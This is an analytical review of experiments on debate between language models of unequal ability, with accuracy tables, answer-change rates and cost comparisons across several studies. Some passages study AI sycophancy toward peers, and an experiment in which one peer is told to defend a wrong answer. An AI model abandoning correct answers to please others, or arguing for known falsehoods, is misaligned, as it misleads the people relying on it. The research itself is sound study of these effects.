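Wynn and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral AI's Mistral-7B. They formed all ten possible groups of three, from three copies of one model to one of each. The groups answered questions from CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday knowledge, MMLU, which covers 57 school and professional subjects, and GSM8K, which contains school math problems. Each test used 100 randomly chosen questions and five random seeds. The groups debated for two rounds and then took a majority vote. In the prompt, the researchers presented the other members' solutions as "additional advice" and told each model to examine them alongside its own before giving an updated answer.

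The three models differ widely in ability. On MMLU, GPT-4o-mini scored 82.6% alone, Llama 55.6% and Mistral 34.0%. The table gives accuracy in percent for some of the mixed groups. The score before debate is the accuracy of a vote on the members' first answers.

| Group | Questions | Vote before debate | Vote after debate | Strongest member alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GPT, 2 Mistral | MMLU | 65.8 | 58.8 | 82.6 |
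| 1 GPT, 2 Mistral | GSM8K | 90.2 | 87.8 | 93.2 |
| 1 GPT, 2 Llama | GSM8K | 88.4 | 92.8 | 93.2 |
| 2 GPT, 1 Mistral | MMLU | 82.8 | 80.8 | 82.6 |
| 2 GPT, 1 Llama | GSM8K | 93.6 | 94.6 | 93.2 |
| 2 Llama, 1 Mistral | MMLU | 51.8 | 43.6 | 55.6 |
| One of each | MMLU | 57.8 | 63.4 | 82.6 |

Across the seven mixed groups and three sets of questions, debate lowered the accuracy of the group's vote in 15 of 21 cases, including all seven on CommonsenseQA. On GSM8K it raised accuracy in four of seven. Only one mixed group, two GPTs and a Llama on GSM8K, scored higher than its strongest member did alone, and its 1.4-point lead is within the margin of error. Asking GPT-4o-mini once would have worked about as well or better. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026), a wider comparison of debate methods, also found that mixed groups only occasionally beat the best group of identical models.

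One of the published transcripts shows how a stronger model can switch from a right answer to a wrong one. The question was how much more likely a die is to show a number above 3 than to show two even numbers in a row. GPT-4o-mini first answered correctly with 25%, which is one half minus one quarter. After reading Llama's and Mistral's solutions, it worked the problem again "keeping in mind the insights provided by the other agents". It then treated the second roll as if the even number from the first roll could not come up again, so the quarter became a sixth and the answer became 33.33%.

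Wynn and colleagues also tracked how each member's answers changed from round to round. Most wrong answers stayed wrong, and more answers changed from right to wrong than from wrong to right. The second round did more damage than the first, because members that had at first kept a right answer became more likely to give it up.

### Did the weaker members harm the stronger one?

Wynn and colleagues conclude that a weaker member disrupts the performance of a stronger one. Their results for unmixed groups, made up of three copies of the same model, cast doubt on this. Three Mistrals lost 9.2 points on MMLU by debating one another, while two Mistrals and a GPT lost 7.0. Three Llamas lost 3.8 points on the same questions, while two Llamas and a GPT gained 3.0. Averaged over all three sets of questions, the unmixed groups lost 2.5 points through debate and the mixed groups lost 2.0. The comparison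 is fair because each of the three models makes up a third of the members in both sets of groups.

Most of the damage in mixed groups occurred in those without GPT. Groups of Llama and Mistral lost an average of 6.3 points, and mixed groups with at least one GPT lost 0.3.

The claim that debate does harm even when stronger models are in the majority rests on small changes. When two GPTs debated with one weaker model, the vote's score fell in five of six cases, but never by more than 2.2 points. None of the six changes is larger than its standard error if the scores before and after debate are treated as independent. The real error may be smaller because both scores come from the same questions, but changes of this size are still weak evidence. If the scores are again treated as independent, the 7.0-point loss for one GPT with two Mistrals and the 4.4-point gain for one GPT with two Llamas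 are each about twice their standard error.

The results for two Llamas with one Mistral support the claim better. This group lost between 6.8 and 8.2 points on each set of questions. But three Llamas, with no weaker member, lost between 3.4 and 4.4 points, so Mistral can account for only about half of the mixed group's loss.

A group's accuracy can also fall without its strongest member changing any answers. One GPT-4o-mini and two Mistrals scored 90.2% on GSM8K before debating. Each Mistral gets about 34% of these questions right, so the right answer got a Mistral vote on at most 68% of them. On at least a fifth of the questions, then, GPT-4o-mini's right answer must have won with only its own vote, presumably because all three members disagreed and the tie went to GPT-4o-mini. If debate then leads both Mistrals to the same wrong answer, they outvote GPT-4o-mini and the group's score drops.

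In the most striking case, voting lowered the score more than debate did. On MMLU, the group of one GPT and two Mistrals scored 16.8 points below GPT alone when the models voted before reading each other's answers. Debate lowered the score by another 7.0 points.

The members' own changes of answer are better evidence than the vote, and members changed from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. In one version of the paper, Wynn and colleagues infer from these changes that stronger models give up right answers more readily than weaker models learn from stronger ones. A count that pools the members can't establish this, because it doesn't show whose answers changed. The pattern is less clear where they report the models separately. On GSM8K, GPT-4o-mini and Mistral were both far less likely to abandon a right answer than Llama, the middle model in strength.

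The experiment also has no self-revision control, so some of the changes may come simply from asking again.

### Isolated answers and a payoff for being right

Models were most likely to abandon a right answer when nobody else in the group shared it, and less likely the more peers agreed with them. Wynn and colleagues take this as a sign of social influence. But a sensible reader would do roughly the same when the peers are more accurate, as when two GPTs disagree with a lone Mistral. Models may also be more likely to stand alone on questions they were unsure about from the start, and those answers might have changed without any peers.

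Another possible cause is sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with the user even at the cost of accuracy. It may come from training on human ratings, and Wynn and colleagues suspected that models also show it toward each other. Political scientists have found that people give less partisan answers to factual questions when they earn money for being right. Wynn and colleagues therefore told the models that each correct answer would earn a fixed payoff and each wrong one nothing, and that their goal was to maximize the total. They also asked the models to analyze all the solutions and maximize the payoff, rather than to use the other models' reasoning as advice.

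The new prompt didn't significantly reduce the number of right answers lost, and in many cases the number went up. Sycophancy could still be a cause, because a promised payoff may be too weak to counter it. But the prompt also gave the models no new way to tell which answer was right. A model that is convinced by its peer's faulty solution will adopt it to earn the payoff, as GPT-4o-mini might have done with the die.

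### A pair that debates only when it disagrees

Vamosi and Forkert tested two reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. The stronger was Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, and the weaker was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, an earlier Qwen model that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained on the reasoning of its much larger R1. The two models answered all 10,112 questions in CLadder, a collection of yes-or-no problems about cause and effect. Each problem is based on an explicit causal model, so the right answer can be calculated. The easiest problems concern associations, such as whether students who drink more coffee get higher test scores. Harder ones ask what would happen if someone made the students drink coffee. The hardest are counterfactual, such as whether Bob, who drank coffee and scored 85%, would have scored lower without it.

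For each question, the program picks one model at random to answer first. The other model reads this answer, looks for flaws and gives its own answer. If they agree, the debate ends. If they don't, the first model reads the objection and either defends its answer or changes it. If they still disagree, the second model replies once more and its answer is final. The models see each other's short explanations but not the long reasoning behind them.

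In the extended version of *CRAwDAD* (2025), Qwen3 and DeepSeek debated whether it is more correct to look at the overall correlation between supply and price than to look at the correlation separately for each level of demand. Demand affects both supply and price, but nobody has observed it. Qwen3 answered no, because demand distorts the overall correlation. DeepSeek reasonably objected that nobody can separate the cases by a quantity they haven't observed, which leaves the overall correlation as the only usable method. Qwen3 replied that the question was about which method is correct in principle, and that being the only usable method doesn't remove the bias. DeepSeek then changed its answer to no.

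Accuracy rose for both models on all three kinds of question.

| Questions | Qwen3, first answer | Qwen3, after debate | DeepSeek, first answer | DeepSeek, after debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Associations | 93.77 | 96.24 | 90.67 | 94.62 |
| Interventions | 89.80 | 93.51 | 77.29 | 89.06 |
| Counterfactuals | 71.53 | 80.35 | 67.94 | 80.04 |
| All | 84.16 | 89.41 | 78.03 | 87.45 |

The two final scores probably cover different questions. The models still disagreed at the end on only 148 questions, about 1.5% of the total, so their scores could differ by at most 1.5 points if both covered every question. They differ by 1.96 points. Each model's figures therefore seem to come from the half of the questions on which it answered first. For those questions, the final score measures the pair's closing answer, which is nearly always also the model's own.

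On this reading, debate still helped the stronger model. Qwen3's first answers were wrong on 15.84% of its questions, and debate removed a net third of those errors, compared with 43% of DeepSeek's. The pair's answer was also 5.25 percentage points more accurate than Qwen3's first answer to the same questions. None of Wynn and colleagues' mixed groups came close to that margin over their stronger member.

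### Who persuaded whom

When the models disagreed, debate corrected wrong answers far more often than it made right ones wrong. DeepSeek yielded more often. Qwen3 was better at defending its right answers (a low corruption rate) but still accepted many corrections (reasonable reception).

Both models also stated their confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. The prompt told them to be confident, because in early trials they had doubted themselves and taken much longer to answer. Their stated confidence never fell below 0.6, and it was generally as high for wrong answers as for right ones. A model was more likely to change its answer when its opponent stated higher confidence. Vamosi and Forkert can't tell whether the more confident objections were better argued or whether the models were swayed by the number itself. If they were swayed by the number, they were relying on a poor indicator of correctness,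 and the condition behind Zhu and colleagues' result on confidence did not hold.

A model that switched to its opponent's answer was also usually more confident in that answer than it had been in its own, while a model that defended its answer lost no confidence under criticism. High confidence at the end of such a debate is therefore not evidence that the answer is right.

Some systems save computing time by starting a debate only when the first model reports low confidence. Here, that rule would have skipped the debate on 577 questions (5.7% of the total) where the first model was more than 90% confident in a wrong answer and the debate corrected it. Disagreement between the two models was the more useful trigger, though it requires a second model to answer every question.

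DeepSeek wrote much shorter replies than Qwen3 during debate, with a median of 249 characters compared with 739. Of DeepSeek's 6,247 replies, 1,412 were no longer than 100 characters, and some were just "yes" or "no". Only 11 of Qwen3's 5,986 replies were that short. DeepSeek's hidden reasoning was about as long as Qwen3's and, in the cases that Vamosi and Forkert inspected, it considered the opponent's argument, but the replies left this out. The short replies probably made DeepSeek less persuasive when it was right, and they may have protected Qwen3 when DeepSeek was wrong.

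### What Qwen3 might have corrected alone

The short replies raise doubts about why Qwen3 improved. A bare "no" contains no argument, but it prompts Qwen3 to check its work. If Qwen3 then finds its own mistake, the gain comes from a second attempt rather than from anything DeepSeek explained.

Vamosi and Forkert have no control that would separate the two, such as having Qwen3 review its own answers without a peer or debate a copy of itself. The full run took 380 hours, which also ruled out several variations they had considered. They did test each model alone on 500 questions with another team's prompt, but the models answered only once, without revising. On the 250 association questions in that test, Qwen3 scored 89.2%, 4.6 points below its first answers in the main experiment. Changing the prompt can therefore change accuracy by nearly as much as the debate did. The debate changes the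 prompt too, since the model that answers second is told to look for flaws and no longer has to work through the seven steps required of the first.

Having Qwen3 revise its answers alone would not be a perfect comparison either. A model working alone has no indication of which answers to recheck, so it may change right answers to wrong ones while looking for errors. A better control would be to tell Qwen3 only that another model disagrees, without giving reasons. If it still gained about five points, a weaker partner would be helping by flagging doubtful answers, and the quality of its arguments would hardly matter.

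Both models are also newer than CLadder (2023), so they may have seen some of its questions in training. That would affect their scores before and after debate alike, so it makes the absolute accuracy less reliable than the gain.

### An earlier test of mismatched pairs

Xiong, Ding and colleagues (2023) had already paired models of clearly unequal ability in *Examining Inter-Consistency of Large Language Models Collaboration*. Their procedure resembles that of Vamosi and Forkert. Two models answer independently, then debate only the questions on which they differ, taking turns for up to six rounds. The prompt includes a warning that the other model's opinion "is not always true", and each model can revise or defend its choice. If they never agree, a vote over all their arguments determines the final answer.

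The unequal pairs were GPT-4 with ChatGPT (then running on GPT-3.5) and ChatGPT with the 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's first LLaMA. For comparison, ChatGPT also debated Davinci-003, an OpenAI model of similar ability. The questions came from e-CARE, which covers everyday causes and effects, and PIQA, which covers physical common sense. Each question has two possible answers, so when two models disagree, exactly one is right. Xiong and colleagues report how often both models were right, and subtracting that from a model's accuracy gives the share of questions that only that model got right. All figures are percentages.

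| Pair, stronger first | Questions | Only stronger right | Only weaker right | Stronger alone | After debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Davinci-003 | e-CARE | 9.6 | 7.7 | 81.5 | 83.7 |
| ChatGPT, Davinci-003 | PIQA | 12.2 | 8.3 | 80.7 | 84.6 |
| GPT-4, ChatGPT | e-CARE | 8.6 | 4.2 | 86.0 | 86.0 |
| GPT-4, ChatGPT | PIQA | 16.2 | 1.7 | 95.2 | 92.7 |
| ChatGPT, LLaMA | e-CARE | 23.7 | 9.2 | 81.5 | 74.9 |
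| ChatGPT, LLaMA | PIQA | 19.5 | 9.3 | 80.7 | 75.8 |

The well-matched pair beat its better member on both sets, but the unequal pairs never did. GPT-4 neither gained nor lost accuracy on e-CARE, where there were about two questions it could lose for each one it could gain. On PIQA there were more than nine. GPT-4 won 89% of the disagreements there, yet the pair scored 2.5 points below GPT-4 alone. As the earlier arithmetic predicts, debate can lower a stronger model's accuracy even when that model wins most of the disagreements.

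That ratio doesn't explain ChatGPT's larger losses against LLaMA, where it was only between two and three to one. Xiong and colleagues attribute these losses to LLaMA's poor debating. LLaMA mostly repeated that its own option was more plausible and didn't try to assess ChatGPT's arguments. ChatGPT still gave in in 40% of the disagreements on e-CARE and 32% on PIQA. Qwen3 also faced many replies with little or no argument, but it gained. Whether an empty objection does harm seems to depend on whether the stronger model rechecks its answer or simply gives in.

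### What could explain the clash

The three experiments overlap in some parts of their design, which helps to narrow down the possible explanations.

| | Wynn and colleagues | Xiong and colleagues, unequal pairs | Vamosi and Forkert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Three | Two | Two |
| Accuracy gap between different models | 15 to 59 points | 4 to 15 points | 6 points |
| Possible answers | Four or five options, or a number | Two | Two |
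| Questions debated | All | Only disagreements | Only disagreements |
| Reasoning models | No | No | Yes |
| Instruction | Use the others' solutions as advice | Revise or defend | Find flaws, be confident, seek consensus |

The size of the gap between the models may partly explain the different results. If errors were independent, Mistral could mislead GPT-4o-mini on about nine MMLU questions for each one it could correct. For DeepSeek and Qwen3, the ratio would be about 1.5 to 1. Real models share many errors, which raises both ratios, but the contrast would probably remain. However, a small gap isn't enough for the stronger model to gain. GPT-4 led ChatGPT by only 4.4 points on e-CARE, less than Qwen3's lead over DeepSeek, and gained nothing.

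Group size also matters, at least when the weaker models are in the majority. When Xiong and colleagues added Davinci-003 to the debate between GPT-4 and ChatGPT, accuracy on PIQA fell from 92.7% to 86.0%, and the share of disagreements that GPT-4 won fell from 89% to 60%. On e-CARE, accuracy fell by about one point. The stronger model can't be outvoted in a pair, but this only limited the harm in the study's unequal pairs and did not prevent it.

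Yes-or-no questions make correction easier because when Qwen3 is wrong and DeepSeek disagrees, DeepSeek must be right. On a question with five options, both can be wrong in different ways. Debating only the disagreements also protects every right answer the two models share, whereas Wynn and colleagues' models had to reconsider even unanimous answers. Both features may have helped Vamosi and Forkert's pair. But Xiong and colleagues' debates had both features too, and the stronger models in those debates still gained nothing from much weaker partners.

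The most obvious remaining difference is the use of reasoning models. In *Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025), seven models, including Qwen3-32B, tried to persuade one another in pairs. Turning on a model's reasoning mode generally made it harder to persuade. Resistance alone would protect wrong answers as much as right ones, so it can't explain why Qwen3 accepted many corrections. Reasoning models may also be better at rechecking a calculation after an objection, which would help them accept correct objections and reject wrong ones. No one has tested this by running the same debate with reasoning switched off.

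The type of question may matter as much as the models involved. CLadder's answers can be worked out step by step, so an objection gives a model something definite to check, while common-sense questions often depend on which option sounds more plausible. Wynn and colleagues' results fit this distinction, since debate made every mixed group worse on CommonsenseQA but improved most of them on GSM8K.

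Neither explanation covers every case, because a stronger model can also gain from debate without long reasoning or a calculable answer. *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment* (2025) paired ordinary models, such as Llama-3 and Gemma-2, on questions about social norms. After one exchange, both models beat their solo scores in 19 of 21 settings, and the stronger one improved more in 14. The solo scores come from single answers, so part of the gains may come from the second attempt, as with Qwen3.

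It is harder to tell whether allowing models to hold their ground helps. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* argues that debates aimed at consensus filter out useful disagreement too early. Vamosi and Forkert's prompt asked for consensus, but it also told the models to be confident and to look for errors in each other's work. Xiong and colleagues allowed their models to defend themselves, and ChatGPT still gave way to LLaMA's unsupported assertions, so permission alone is evidently not enough. The instruction to be confident may have done more, but Vamosi and Forkert did not have time to test the prompt without it.

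## Experiments that measure how much ability passes from one model to the other

A group's score can rise because several models each contribute part of a solution, or because one capable model passes its answers to the rest. Nilayam and colleagues call the first capability composition and the second capability transfer. The difference affects whether a debate is worth paying for, because a single call to the capable model could replace a group that only passes on its answers. To distinguish the two, they measured how much of a stronger peer's advantage passes to the receiving model.

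### Swapping one model in a panel of three

Each comparison has a receiver, a peer and a set of questions, and the researchers call this combination a direction. They run four panels on the same questions. The first has three copies of the receiver. The second has three copies of the peer, to measure the peer's accuracy under the same conditions. The third has two receivers and one peer. The fourth has the same members as the third, but the researchers tell the peer to defend a wrong answer. In each panel, the models answer independently and then debate for four rounds.

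The receiver's gain is its change in accuracy after the first exchange in the mixed panel, minus its change in a panel of its own copies. Llama-70B's accuracy on the harder MATH-500 problems rose by about 26 points when it debated GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. It fell by about 2 points when Llama-70B debated its own copies, because the model changed more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones. The reported gain is therefore 28.2 points.

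The table lists the nine directions in order of capability gap. Accuracy and reception are in percent, and the gap and gain are in points.

| Receiver | Peer | Questions | Receiver's accuracy | Peer's accuracy | Gap | Reception | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | Qwen-7B | MATH-500 | 67.8 | 58.1 | −9.7 | 14.7 | +1.0 |
| Qwen-7B | Llama-8B | GSM8K | 91.9 | 87.1 | −4.8 | 36.9 | +0.6 |
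| Gemini-2.5-Flash | GPT-4.1 | MATH-500 | 79.4 | 75.9 | −3.5 | 32.5 | −0.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | Gemini-2.5-Flash | MATH-500 | 75.9 | 79.4 | +3.5 | 83.3 | +4.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | GPT-OSS-120B | MATH-500 | 75.9 | 80.2 | +4.3 | 83.1 | +4.8 |
| Llama-8B | Qwen-7B | GSM8K | 87.1 | 91.9 | +4.8 | 78.5 | +3.6 |
| Qwen-72B | GPT-OSS-120B | MATH-500 | 66.5 | 81.2 | +14.7 | 63.0 | +11.1 |
| Llama-1B | Gemma-2B | GSM8K | 37.7 | 61.0 | +23.3 | 17.9 | +5.0 |
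| Llama-70B | GPT-OSS-120B | MATH-500 | 44.2 | 80.2 | +36.0 | 71.0 | +28.2 |

All six receivers with a stronger peer gained, by an average of 9.58 points. Most of the gain came from correcting wrong answers. Llama-1B's result is the least certain because it comes from one run on 100 questions, while the other directions have three runs on 262 or 1,319 questions.

*Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers* (Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues, 2026) gives more detail on Llama-70B and GPT-OSS. Llama-70B moved from a wrong answer to the right one in 1.3% of cases when it debated its own copies, and in 27.3% when the panel included GPT-OSS. Changes that ended in a wrong answer, including swaps of one wrong answer for another, rose only from 11.0% to 14.8%. By the last round, Llama-70B scored 71% with GPT-OSS in the panel, compared with 42% among its copies. The models and problems are the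 same as in the table, so this is not independent confirmation.

### The gap multiplied by reception

A large gap is not enough for a large gain. Llama-1B had a peer 23.3 points better than itself but became right in only 17.9% of the cases where it began wrong and the peer began right. Qwen-72B had a smaller gap, 14.7 points, but a reception of 63.0%, and it gained more than twice as much. Nilayam and colleagues found that the product of the two quantities describes the gains well. With the gap in points and reception as a fraction, their fitted line is approximately

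gain = 0.6 + 1.09 × gap × reception

where a negative gap counts as zero. The constant of 0.6 follows from the predictions they publish. The formula accounts for 99.5% of the variation in gain across the nine directions (an R² of .995), compared with 77.6% for the gap alone.

Most of the data don't show reception to be as important as that comparison suggests. When Nilayam and colleagues leave out Llama-1B, the gap alone accounts for 99.3% and the product for 99.5%. So almost all of the advantage of including reception comes from the direction with the least data.

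Reception at least reflects something the peer contributes. When the peer was also wrong, initially wrong receivers became right only 2% to 14% of the time, less often in every direction than with a correct peer. This comparison probably overstates the peer's effect somewhat, since questions that both models miss are likely to be harder.

### One receiver with different peers

The comparisons with Qwen-7B are a cleaner test because Nilayam and colleagues paired it with several stronger peers on the same MATH-500 problems. They chose the Gemma and GPT-OSS comparisons after they had the formula and did not use either in the original fit.

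| Peer of Qwen-7B | Gap | Reception | Gap × reception | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-72B | 7.1 | 52.2% | 3.7 | +3.4 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 9.1 | 62.2% | 5.7 | +7.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 21.5 | 60.4% | 13.0 | +16.9 |

When Qwen-7B's peer was GPT-OSS instead of the weaker Gemma, the gap and the gain were both more than twice as large, while reception was nearly the same. Qwen-7B corrected 25% of its wrong answers with Gemma and 43% with GPT-OSS. It also lost fewer right answers with GPT-OSS (2.2%) than with Gemma (4.7%).

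The gain with Gemma is larger than the simple product because the two models fail on different questions. Only Gemma was right on 16.5% of the questions, well above the 9.1-point accuracy gap, and only Qwen-7B was right on 7.5%. Qwen-7B accepted 62% of Gemma's corrections, which gained it 10.2 points, and gave up 31% of the answers that only it had right, which lost it 2.4. The net gain of 7.9 points matches the measured gain.

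This accounting also shows why the formula is partly guaranteed to fit well. Suppose a receiver gets 50 of 100 questions right, and a peer gets those same 50 and another 20. The gap is 20 points, and the receiver could improve on each of those 20 questions. If its reception is 60%, it gains 12 points, which is the gap times reception. As long as the receiver changes few other answers, the formula only restates the definition of reception.

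Llama-70B and GPT-OSS come close to this situation. Only GPT-OSS was right on 38.1% of the questions, and only Llama-70B was right on 2.0%. Their gain is also by far the largest of the nine, so it strongly influences the fit. Nilayam and colleagues acknowledge the problem and add that reception and gain come from the same round-1 answers, so they are not independent measurements.

Predicting a model's gain with one peer from its reception measured with another avoids part of this circularity. Nilayam and colleagues used the fitted line and Qwen-7B's reception with Gemma to predict a gain of 15.1 points with GPT-OSS, and the observed gain was 16.9. Reception measured with GPT-OSS predicted a gain of 6.6 points with Gemma, and the observed gain was 7.9. Qwen-7B's behavior with one peer therefore helped predict its gain from the other.

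The test is small, with only one receiver and one set of problems, and the uncertainty range for the difference in reception runs from 13 points lower with GPT-OSS to 10 points higher. Both predictions were too low. For Qwen-72B, which the researchers did not use as a test, the predicted gain from the same line and Gemma's reception would be about 5.4 points, but the actual gain was 3.4. Errors of one to two points are small relative to a gain of 17 points but large relative to a gain of 3.

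Reception also varies with the task, so a figure from one set of questions may not apply to another. Gemma-3-12B accepted 14.7% of Qwen-7B's right corrections on MATH-500 and 62.5% on a set of factual questions. Predicting a gain requires measuring both the gap and reception on questions that have known answers and resemble those the panel will face.

### A stronger receiver with a weaker peer

The stronger model is the receiver in the first three directions of the table. On average, it gained 0.49 points over its own copies, which is indistinguishable from no effect, and its corruption rate rose by 0.76 points. With only three directions, the smallest *p*-value possible in the significance test that Nilayam and colleagues use is .25, so the test could not have detected even a consistent effect.

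They also tested Gemma with Qwen-7B on 300 questions from MuSiQue, a dataset whose questions require combining several facts. Qwen-7B was 10.8 points less accurate than Gemma, but it influenced Gemma's answers far more than it had on math. Compared with Gemma debating copies of itself, recovery rose by 9.67 points and corruption by 9.25. Gemma began with slightly more wrong answers than right ones, so the two changes nearly cancelled, leaving an accuracy gain of 1.17 points, with an uncertainty range from a loss of 2.6 points to a gain of 5.0.

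These results can be compared with the theory's break-even factor, which is the share of questions only the stronger model gets right divided by the share only the weaker model gets right. The table gives the figures for all four cases, with shares in percent.

| Stronger receiver and weaker peer | Only receiver right | Only peer right | Factor needed | Right corrections accepted | Right answers given up | Factor achieved |
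|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma and Qwen-7B, MATH-500 | 16.4 | 7.4 | 2.2 | 14.7 | 5.8 | 2.5 |
| Qwen-7B and Llama-8B, GSM8K | 8.6 | 3.1 | 2.8 | 36.9 | 5.7 | 6.5 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash and GPT-4.1, MATH-500 | 10.2 | 7.2 | 1.4 | 32.5 | 7.5 | 4.3 |
| Gemma and Qwen-7B, MuSiQue | 21.8 | 10.7 | 2.0 | 62.5 | 23.7 | 2.6 |

The stronger model met the threshold every time, though Gemma did so only narrowly on MATH-500. On math, the stronger model rarely adopted Qwen-7B's answers, so it lost little but missed about six in seven of the corrections it could have used. On MuSiQue, it accepted most of the useful corrections but lost nearly a quarter of the answers that it alone had right.

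A weaker peer therefore does not necessarily make a stronger model less accurate, but many of the stronger model's answers can change even when its accuracy stays about the same. On MuSiQue, Gemma replaced a right answer with a wrong one on about 5% of all questions, although its overall accuracy barely changed. Some of these changes may be only in wording, because the scoring requires an exact match with an accepted answer. Gemma's first answers scored 46% on that measure and 59% on one that gives partial credit when only some of the words match.

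The main limit is that the stronger model always held the majority. Each stronger receiver read one message from a weaker peer and one from a copy of itself. With sampling randomness turned off, Gemma's three copies were always either all right or all wrong in round 0 on MATH-500. A Gemma receiver that began with a right answer therefore saw a copy of itself support that answer, though the copy added no independent evidence. We can't tell from these results how Gemma would have fared against two Qwens. Nilayam and colleagues publish the stronger peer's round-by-round scores for four of the panels in which two weaker models outnumbered it. In three of those four, it ended the debate less accurate than it began.

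The figures also cover only one exchange. After four, Gemini-2.5-Flash had gained about one point less with GPT-4.1 than among its own copies, judging by the published round-by-round scores. Gemma's gain on MuSiQue had grown to 2.3 points, which was still within the margin of error. Neither result conflicts with the falling group scores that Wynn and colleagues found, since a majority of weaker models can outvote the stronger one without changing its answer.

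### What the panel adds to its best member

A panel may not be worth running even if the receiver gains a lot from it. In five panels, Nilayam and colleagues compared the majority's answer with the answer from the peer they call the influential member. The table shows the result from the best round for each measure, in percent.

| Panel | Peer among its own copies | Peer in the mixed panel | Majority of the mixed panel | At least one member right |
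|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 Llama-70B, 1 GPT-OSS-120B | 81.1 | 80.4 | 72.8 | 83.6 |
| 2 GPT-4.1, 1 GPT-OSS-120B | 80.8 | 81.4 | 81.4 | 87.2 |
| 2 GPT-4.1, 1 Gemini-2.5-Flash | 81.6 | 82.5 | 82.5 | 87.2 |
| 2 Gemini-2.5-Flash, 1 GPT-4.1 | 75.9 | 82.7 | 82.7 | 87.4 |
| 2 Llama-1B, 1 Gemma-2B | 61.0 | 61.0 | 48.0 | 71.0 |

The majority vote never beat the peer's best score within the panel. Nilayam and colleagues take this as evidence that the panel's ability comes from one member. But the peer also reads the others' answers, which may have raised its score. GPT-4.1 scored 75.9% in a panel with copies of itself and 82.7% in one with two Gemini models.

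A stricter test compares each mixed panel with a panel made up only of copies of its stronger model. The three panels of closely matched models beat that baseline by 0.6 to 1.1 points, while the two with a large gap in ability fell 8.3 and 13.0 points short. All these figures use the best round, which can't be identified without the answer key, so a lead of one point is weak evidence for composition. The results do suggest that mixed panels are most likely to add something when the models are similar in ability.

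On 7% to 30% of all questions, depending on the panel, at least one member began with the right answer but the majority was wrong at the end of the debate. This happened 3.6 to 30 times as often as the panel finding a right answer that no member had started with.

Debate also uses many more tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Across nine directions with a stronger peer, the full debate used 41 to 87 times as many tokens as one call to that peer, with a median of 62, because it takes fifteen calls and every prompt from round 1 on also contains two other responses. The majority answer, even in its best round, beat the peer's single first answer in only three of the nine directions.

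Token counts don't translate directly into cost, because a small receiver's tokens may be much cheaper than its peer's. A shorter debate would also cost less, and Qwen-7B made 16.9 points of its eventual 21.4-point gain in its first exchange with GPT-OSS. Nilayam and colleagues suggest that debate may still be useful when access to the stronger model is limited or expensive. This is hard to reconcile with their own protocol, which calls the stronger model five times per question when one call would usually give an answer at least as good.

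The accuracy a model gains from a peer also depends on whether the peer is trying to argue for the right answer. When the researchers told the peer to defend a wrong answer, the receiving models were on average slightly less accurate than when they debated copies of themselves.

### The case for mixing models

Zhang and colleagues (2025) were more hopeful about mixed panels. According to Nilayam and colleagues, Zhang's team compared debate methods across many models and benchmarks and found that debate often did worse than simpler ways of using a model, but that combining different models was a fairly reliable remedy.

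Both findings can be true because they use different points of comparison. A debate among copies of a weak model clearly improves when a stronger model replaces one copy, as all six positive-gap directions show. These results don't show that the improvement came from the difference between the models, since the new model was also better. The small lead of the GPT-4.1 and Gemini panels supports Zhang and colleagues more directly, because these models are close in ability and each is right on questions that the other misses.

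Nilayam and colleagues also tried to create variety without a difference in ability. They gave three copies of Gemma-3-12B different instructions (to be careful, critical or concise) and different amounts of randomness. The share of MATH-500 problems that at least one copy got right in round 0 rose from 67.8% to 70.0%, but the majority's best score fell from 67.9% to 63.7%. The varied copies were less accurate from the start, at 60.3% on average. Debate raised the majority's score by about three points, not nearly enough to make up the loss.

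A larger experiment separates the effect of mixing models from the effect of debate. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) tested 80 teams of three different small models on arithmetic, school math, exam questions and common sense. Each model answered alone and revised twice, which produced nine responses per question, and the team then voted. The comparison was a vote over nine independent answers from the same three models. Debate scored 88.4% and the plain vote 89.4%. A second set of questions gave nearly the same difference.

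Mixing models had some benefits in these debates. When the first answers produced a wrong majority, mixed teams overturned it 64% of the time, compared with 43% for teams of copies. In 19 combinations of team and task, the mixed debate beat its best member's single answer by at least 10 points. In those cases, debate improved on the best member by 13.5 points on average, while a plain vote improved on it by 16.4. Ferreira and colleagues therefore recommend combining several small models and skipping the discussion.

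Part of that benefit may come from collecting more answers. On exam questions, LFM2.5-8B, one of the small models in the experiment, scored 61% with one answer and 79% with a vote over nine of its own answers. Granite-4.1-8B rose from 67% to 82%. A mixed team that beats a model's single answer by 10 points could therefore still score lower than a vote over nine answers from that model.

The strength of the members mattered more than their variety. Ferreira and colleagues sorted the models into strong, middling and weak. Debates among three strong models scored 93.7% on average, those with two strong models and one weak model 91.7%, and those among three weak models 75.6%. Debate was significantly better than the vote only for the all-strong teams, by 0.44 points. Doubling the stronger model in a two-model team still left debate 2.7 points below a vote drawn from the same models in the same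 proportions.

Bertalanič and Fortuna found that mixed teams did worse than teams made up only of copies of their best member in six of eight cases. On GSM-Hard, a team of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B scored 33.7% in debate, while a team of Qwen copies scored 58.8%. Accuracy followed a similar pattern when the models revised their answers without seeing each other's work, so much of the loss probably came from adding Llama rather than from the exchange. These were single runs on 100 questions per task.

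The overhead of debate looks smaller in these experiments because the alternative also involves several calls. Ferreira and colleagues' debates used 3.4 times as many tokens as the same number of independent answers and took 1.6 times as long. Nearly all the extra tokens came from rereading earlier responses. Bertalanič and Fortuna's mixed teams used 2.2 to 3.0 times as many tokens as models revising alone.

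Some reported failures of debate may be technical. Ferreira and colleagues noticed that long discussions could exceed the amount of text a model was set up to handle. The model then returned an empty answer, which the scoring program counted as wrong. In their tests with copies of one model, debate at first scored 1.8 points below independent sampling, but the difference almost vanished once they raised the text limit for the affected models. They made this correction before comparing mixed teams, so the text limit does not explain the one-point deficit there.

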